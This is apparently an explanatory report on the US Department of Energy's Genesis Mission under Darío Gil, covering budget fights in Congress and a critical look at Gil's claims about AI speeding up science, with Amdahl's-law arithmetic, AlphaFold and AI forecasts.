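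Genesis has almost certainly displaced some other research, because DOE paid for the main competition from budgets that could have funded other work. The evidence is much weaker for the physicists' claim that Genesis caused a one-third cut in their field.

### What the administration asked for

For fiscal 2026, Trump asked Congress to cut the Office of Science budget by about $1.1 billion. Congress refused, and the law he signed in January 2026 provided $8.4 billion, $160 million more than the year before, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Some official tables show $8.25 billion. The difference is money that Congress moved from the 2021 infrastructure law, as Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Cuts Dept of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding* explains.

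The administration requested almost the same cut for fiscal 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) puts the request at $7.139 billion, 13% below the lower of the two 2026 figures. Most of the reductions would fall on research, while many programmes would get small increases for running projects.

| Office of Science programme | Change requested for 2027 | Main effects |
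|---|---|---|
| Biological and environmental research | −54% | Ends most atmospheric and environmental research |
| Basic energy sciences (chemistry and materials) | −20% | Budget falls by more than $500 million |
| High energy physics | −9% | Mostly less research |
| Nuclear physics | −9% | $62.1 million less for research |
| Fusion | −6% | More research at home, 55% less for the international reactor ITER |
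| Advanced computing | −1% | Less mathematics and computing research, more AI partnerships |

Zhang reports that the administration wanted to cut funding for the modelling of Earth and environmental systems by 76% and concentrate the remaining work on "harnessing AI" and Gil's Genesis Mission.

The same request included $1.2 billion for the Office of AI and Quantum. Most of the description concerns Lux and two other AI supercomputers, Equinox and Solstice, at Oak Ridge and Argonne. The money would pay to operate them, improve the buildings and power supplies around them, and support work on quantum computers. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, the total for all of Gil's offices would have been $8.38 billion, up $116 million. The Office of Science would have received about $1.1 billion less, and AI and quantum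 computing $1.2 billion more.

The administration wanted to take the $1.2 billion from unspent infrastructure-law funds for hydrogen hubs (regional networks for making and using hydrogen fuel), not from the Office of Science. Congress could therefore have accepted the AI money and refused the science cuts, or the reverse.

### What Congress has offered instead

Appropriators in both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion. The House committee's bill leaves out the transfer from the infrastructure law and provides no money for the separate Office of Fusion, for which DOE had asked $10 million. But it would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, which the House Appropriations Committee says includes more for AI and the Genesis Mission. Biological and environmental research would get $800 million, about twice what the administration requested. The committee supports the mission but wants more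 detail about its costs and the infrastructure it needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU).

The Senate's appropriators released their draft on 12 November. It recommends a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices, Wilkinson reports. That is less than 40% of $1.2 billion, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the larger one was for a single office and mostly for supercomputers. DOE could also spend less than the ceiling. The ceiling might reassure the nuclear physicists, because it would limit how much those three offices could move from other research into Genesis.

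Neither bill is law. DOE and its laboratories are running on fiscal 2026 funding under a temporary measure that expires on 11 December 2026. Lawmakers returned from their Thanksgiving break with less than two weeks to agree.

Gil has spent months asking Congress for more funding. "I have no bigger priority in my life than Congress," he told Wilkinson, and he said his team had given committees demonstrations and technical help. He argues that a ten-year programme can't reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, he has been especially vocal about the government's shortage of AI supercomputers.

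The main competition drew more than 5,000 proposals, which suggests that scientists could use more money. The proposals are weaker evidence of enthusiasm for AI, because researchers who expect to lose their ordinary grants will apply for whatever funding is available. Gil's position is also awkward, because the administration he serves has twice asked Congress to cut the largest office he oversees.

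### The National Science Foundation

Some critics of the mission's finances are concerned about research outside DOE. The administration's 2027 request would cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 54%, according to APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026). Asad Ramzanali, a senior official in the White House science office under Biden, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should be part of a larger federal research portfolio, not a substitute for other agencies' work. Deborah Ross, a Democrat from North Carolina on the House Science Committee, was enthusiastic about Genesis but told Gil that cuts, cancelled grants and the firing of "world-class scientists" would affect the mission.

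The objection is strong because the mission relies on people and data that other programmes produce. Gil calls universities "a pillar" of the mission and wants many more students who know both physical science and computing. NSF pays for much of the university research in which such students train. AI models also need new measurements to learn from, and closing laboratories would reduce the supply. If AI makes scientists twice as productive, the country might eventually get the same results from a smaller budget, but Gil's target for that doubling is a decade away and the cuts would begin in 2027.

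Congress has so far prevented the worst of the proposed cuts. It gave NSF less in fiscal 2026 than in 2025 but rejected the deep cut the White House wanted (Zhang, 2026, *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*). For 2027, House appropriators backed a 20% cut, while Senate appropriators backed a modest increase (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*).

Even a full appropriation doesn't help researchers until the agency awards the money. By mid-April 2026, NSF had made only 613 grants in the fiscal year, about a fifth of the usual number by that date. APS News took the count from Grant Witness, which tracks federal research grants and found the shortfall in every NSF directorate.

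## What does Gil say about AI, and how well do his claims hold up?

Gil's requests for money depend on what he expects AI to do for science. He has made much the same case since his last year at IBM: computing is changing faster than it has in decades, research will change with it, and the United States can't let China get ahead. Much of this is reasonable, but his largest numbers describe single computing tasks, and he sometimes applies them to whole countries.

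### AI as a scientific instrument

In the winter of 2025, while he still ran IBM Research, Gil summed up the state of computing for Issues in Science and Technology as "bits plus neurons plus qubits", meaning conventional computing, AI and quantum computers. He expected more change in computing over the next five years than in the previous 40 or 50.

By November 2025 the slogan had become "High Performance Computing + AI + quantum". In his letter to staff (Department of Energy, 2025), Gil explained why he wanted all three. Conventional programs calculate from known equations, while AI models can learn from data because "nature has structure". Quantum computers could simulate atoms and molecules more directly because they would follow the same physical rules. Gil sensibly promised exponential speed-ups from quantum computers only for "certain critical problems".

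In June 2026 Gil told Scientific American that AI and quantum computing were "the new scientific instruments of our time". He said that telescopes and microscopes had changed how people see things that are very large, far away or small, and that the new instruments would do the same for "the very complex".

The comparison works insofar as a microscope is useful in many fields and lets scientists ask new questions. But a telescope collects new light, while an AI model works from data already collected. Zhang (2026) describes an example in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*. In February 2026, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory showed Gil a foundation model for nuclear and particle physics. Their study used 300 petabytes (300 million gigabytes) of data from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which finished its last run that week. Researchers may find more in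 those data with a better model, but they will need another machine to make new measurements.

AI is already an instrument in Gil's sense, but quantum computers mostly aren't yet, so that half of his claim is still a forecast. Gil told Scientific American that the first fault-tolerant quantum computers, with hundreds of logical qubits, were "just a few years away". A logical qubit is a group of physical qubits that together correct their own errors.

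Gil describes AI more modestly to scientists. "AI is a tool," he told the Brookhaven staff, adding that DOE was not doing this "because we're AI lovers". He criticised DOE's earlier Exascale Computing Project, which produced the first American computer capable of a billion billion calculations a second, for focusing too much on the computing office and too little on physics, chemistry and biology. He complains in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026) that discussion of the mission is "overly centric on the AI".

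### How much faster does AI make research?

Gil told the House Science Committee in December 2025 that AI models brought "accelerations of 100x, 1,000x, 10,000x" over traditional systems, Zhang reported. Two months later he predicted that scientific research could become a hundred times faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). The first claim is about computing, which is much easier to speed up than research as a whole.

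Surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slow simulations, are the best support for the first claim. Researchers test a surrogate on simulation runs kept out of its training. If it passes, they can use it for new inputs within the range the training covered. Outside that range its answers may be badly wrong, and even within it the model will reproduce any mistakes in the original simulation.

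A speed-up of 10,000 times is quite possible for one prediction, but that figure leaves out the computing time needed to produce the training data. Suppose engineers want to compare designs for a turbine blade. One airflow simulation takes ten hours, and the surrogate takes 3.6 seconds. The engineers run 1,000 simulations to train the surrogate, which takes 10,000 hours of computing. If they only want to compare 500 designs, it would be faster to simulate them all. If they want to compare a million, the surrogate needs another 1,000 hours, for a total of 11,000, while the simulation would need 10 million. The overall speed-up is then about 900 times, which is still very large.

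The rest of the project limits the gain much more. In a ten-month project, for example, simulation might take three months, while making samples, waiting for equipment, running experiments and interpreting the results take the other seven. If AI made the simulation 10,000 times faster, it would take about 13 minutes, but the project would still take seven months, making it only about 1.4 times faster overall.

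Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). The table shows how much the overall speedup depends on *p*.

| Share of the project that AI speeds up | Whole project, if that share runs 100 times faster | Whole project, if that share runs 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
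| 30% | 1.4 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
| 50% | 2.0 times faster | 2.0 times faster |
| 90% | 9 times faster | 10 times faster |
| 99% | 50 times faster | 99 times faster |

A hundredfold acceleration of research would therefore require AI to speed up more than 99% of the work, including laboratory work, paperwork and waiting. Gil's official target of doubling scientific productivity is much more believable. In his letter, he set an earlier deadline for the National Laboratories, which are to double theirs in five years.

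Gil can fairly reply that fast simulation may also reduce the number of experiments, because a team that screens a million designs may choose better ones. He also wants to automate the other steps, as in the workflows he described to the House committee. That would save some of the seven months, though cells would still need time to grow and materials to wear out.

### What AlphaFold does and doesn't replace

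Gil's favourite evidence that AI can transform a field is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He told Scientific American that scientists had determined roughly 200,000 protein structures over 50 years of "painstaking experimental work", and that AI had raised the number to more than 200 million in a few years, which he called "a step change".

The apparent thousandfold increase compares 200,000 measured structures with 200 million predicted ones, each with estimates of how reliable its parts are. A biologist who needs a first idea of a protein's shape can now look it up, which may save months and help in planning experiments. A single predicted shape generally doesn't show how the protein moves, and it can't establish whether a drug that fits the protein will help a patient. Researchers still have to measure structures where the estimated reliability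 is low or where small errors would matter, as they often do in drug design.

AlphaFold also learned from the measured structures. Gil gives them due credit, noting that the Protein Data Bank, which collects them, dates from 1971 and was partly a Brookhaven project. His example is also a good argument for paying for slow experimental work, because DeepMind would have had far less to train on without 50 years of measurements in a shared collection.

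Most fields have nothing comparable. Gil conceded at Brookhaven that some problems lack suitable data and that others need AI methods that don't exist yet. He looks for problems with "good data scaling laws", where a model keeps improving as researchers make it larger and train it on more data. The Brookhaven physicists said their model met this test. The test is useful for deciding which projects deserve more computing, but it only shows that a model is getting better at its training task, and scientists still have to judge whether that task matters.

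### Could a rival gain an unrecoverable lead?

Gil calls China the United States' "most formidable competitor and adversary". He warned the House committee that if an adversary changed its methods first, "they won't be 10% better. They'll be 1,000x better". Tech Policy Press reported that at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in April 2026, he spoke of "strategic surprise" and a rival doing things "beyond your ability to recover".

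The thousandfold figure doesn't follow from his evidence. By the arithmetic above, a country whose simulations became 1,000 times faster might finish typical projects 1.4 times faster. That lead would be valuable and could become large over ten years, but the other country could catch up by adopting the same methods. This would be easier because scientists publish much of what they learn and anyone can download an open model.

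In a memo that Tech Policy Press describes, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University argues that the advantage in AI will go to the country that spreads it best through its research and production. He doubts that the competition is a sprint to one breakthrough. If he is right, skills, infrastructure and ties between universities and industry would matter more than having the best system first.

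Much of Gil's programme fits Ding's argument better than Gil's speeches do, because a shared platform and training for tens of thousands of scientists are ways to spread a technology. But if Ding is right, cuts to university research are a bigger danger than a delay of a few months in the laboratories, because most young scientists would learn to use AI at universities.

Gil's warning is stronger for a few technologies. A country that secretly built a quantum computer able to break common encryption could read messages its rivals thought were safe, and the rivals couldn't make those messages secret again. Some weapons research might produce similar surprises. These cases justify urgency in those fields, but Gil applies the warning to science and engineering in general.

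### Should young scientists ignore the forecasters?

When Scientific American asked Gil for his best advice to an early-career scientist, he said to "ignore all the AI luminaries and prognosticators predicting the obsolescence of your expertise". He argued that deep knowledge of a field gives "direction, meaning and rigor" to even the most powerful tools, and that people aren't about to run out of hard problems.

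That was in June 2026. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard questions. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. The same month, Anthropic announced a faster algorithm for a basic logic problem in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm with no human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

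These results make it hard to argue that original work at the highest level needs a human expert. They are weaker evidence about the laboratory sciences, because a computer can check a proof in full, so an AI system can try many ideas and quickly learn which ones work, while a chemist has to make the compound. Even in mathematics, people still contributed. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that researchers posted simpler proofs of that month's result on the logic problem within days.

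The forecasts differ widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published in November, the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Later that month, in a debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. A student who began a doctorate in autumn 2026 would probably not finish before 2028. A scientist who is 25 now would be about 39 when full automation arrived on Erdil's forecast.

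Both forecasts could be wrong, but Gil gives no argument against them. He bases his case on how scientists use today's tools. In the same interview he praises systems that can "generate hypotheses, design experiments, execute them and analyze results", which is much of what scientists do. He also has a reason to sound encouraging, since he wants to train 100,000 scientists and engineers. "We need more of them, and we need all of them," he said at an Amazon Web Services event, according to Nextgov.

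His advice to learn a field deeply is probably sound, because as long as AI systems need supervision, someone has to choose the problems and recognise bad answers. Telling students to ignore the forecasts is poor advice, because they might reasonably use forecasts to decide how long to train, or whether to learn experimental skills that are harder to automate.

DOE is planning its training on the assumption that expertise will change. In October 2026, it opened a graduate fellowship that includes "dual-competency training" and research at the National Laboratories and with companies (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership*, 2026).

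### Open models and trustworthy results

Gil supported open models at IBM, where he helped create the AI Alliance, and he still partly supports them in government. FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals* reports that he told the House committee the Genesis platform would use some open-weight models, while DOE would classify others and handle them like sensitive data. A mix of open and classified models was probably unavoidable because the laboratories also work on nuclear weapons.

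It is harder to reconcile with what he has written about scientific evidence. The day after the mission's launch, *Science* published an opinion article by Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler. According to AIP, they argued that AI can become "a true partner in science" only if others can verify the results researchers get from it, which means opening the data, methods, code and outputs to public scrutiny. Outsiders can't examine a classified model this way, and they can examine a company's closed model only in part. Scientists can still test such a model's predictions by experiment, which for many purposes is the more important check.

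Gil told a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory podcast that the Genesis Mission was "science first, and not AI first". Lori Diachin, a senior computing official at the laboratory, was blunter on the same programme: "You can't necessarily trust what's coming out of an AI model." Diachin thinks responsibility has to stay with a human. That will become harder as the mission succeeds, because people can't check a billion simulated cases one by one.

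### Risk and regulation

Gil discusses the risk of attack more readily than any other danger from AI. He told FedScoop in February 2026 that the Genesis teams had included "a red-team, blue-team element" from the first day, in which one group attacks the system and another defends it, both using powerful AI. The teams also consider spying and how they share information.

At the December 2025 hearing, lawmakers asked about AI agents with too much freedom to act and about adversaries who might copy the mission's models. Gil promised "a tremendous amount" of protection, then returned to the need to "run faster". He said that if there was "one single failure mode", it was that DOE wouldn't move fast enough.

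That leaves out an obvious risk, which is that the AI agents themselves make mistakes. The mission is connecting them to supercomputers, laboratory equipment and, eventually, power-grid planning. A mistake there could waste months of work or give planners false confidence, and greater speed would give people less time to notice. Gil's red teams may well test for this, but he described them as a defence against attackers.

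A search of Gil's interviews, testimony and letters since he took office found little about the risks of advanced AI itself, such as people losing control of very capable systems, and no detailed position on how the government should regulate AI companies. When he told Axios that the government should be more "proactive", he was arguing that it should do more to shape technology before a crisis hits or China takes the lead. He didn't propose testing or licensing models in the interview. Regulation isn't his job, but the laboratories he oversees have expertise that regulators would need.

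He has described public distrust mainly as a communication problem. At the Amazon event, he said the industry "has not done a wonderful job telling the AI story" and that he wanted to bring the subject "back to purpose". Useful discoveries may make people warmer towards AI, but they won't resolve worries about losing a job or about who controls the technology.

### "Super Intelligence"

In October 2026 DOE began writing "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". Its July announcement of the first Genesis projects had called them "AI-Driven". The change followed an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

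Trump had proposed the name at the United Nations about a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a poll on his social network, Truth Social, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, notes that the order cites no other consultation. The order covers agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants.

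Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. The order instead gives SI the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A surrogate model that predicts the airflow over a turbine blade would count as SI. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

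Gil used the term in DOE's announcement of 8 October, where he praised "the promise of Super Intelligence for science" and described teams that had combined SI with scientific expertise. This is weak evidence that he prefers the term, because the order required DOE to use it in public statements. The department hasn't used it consistently. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that half of the 12 large projects in that announcement still had "AI" in their descriptions.
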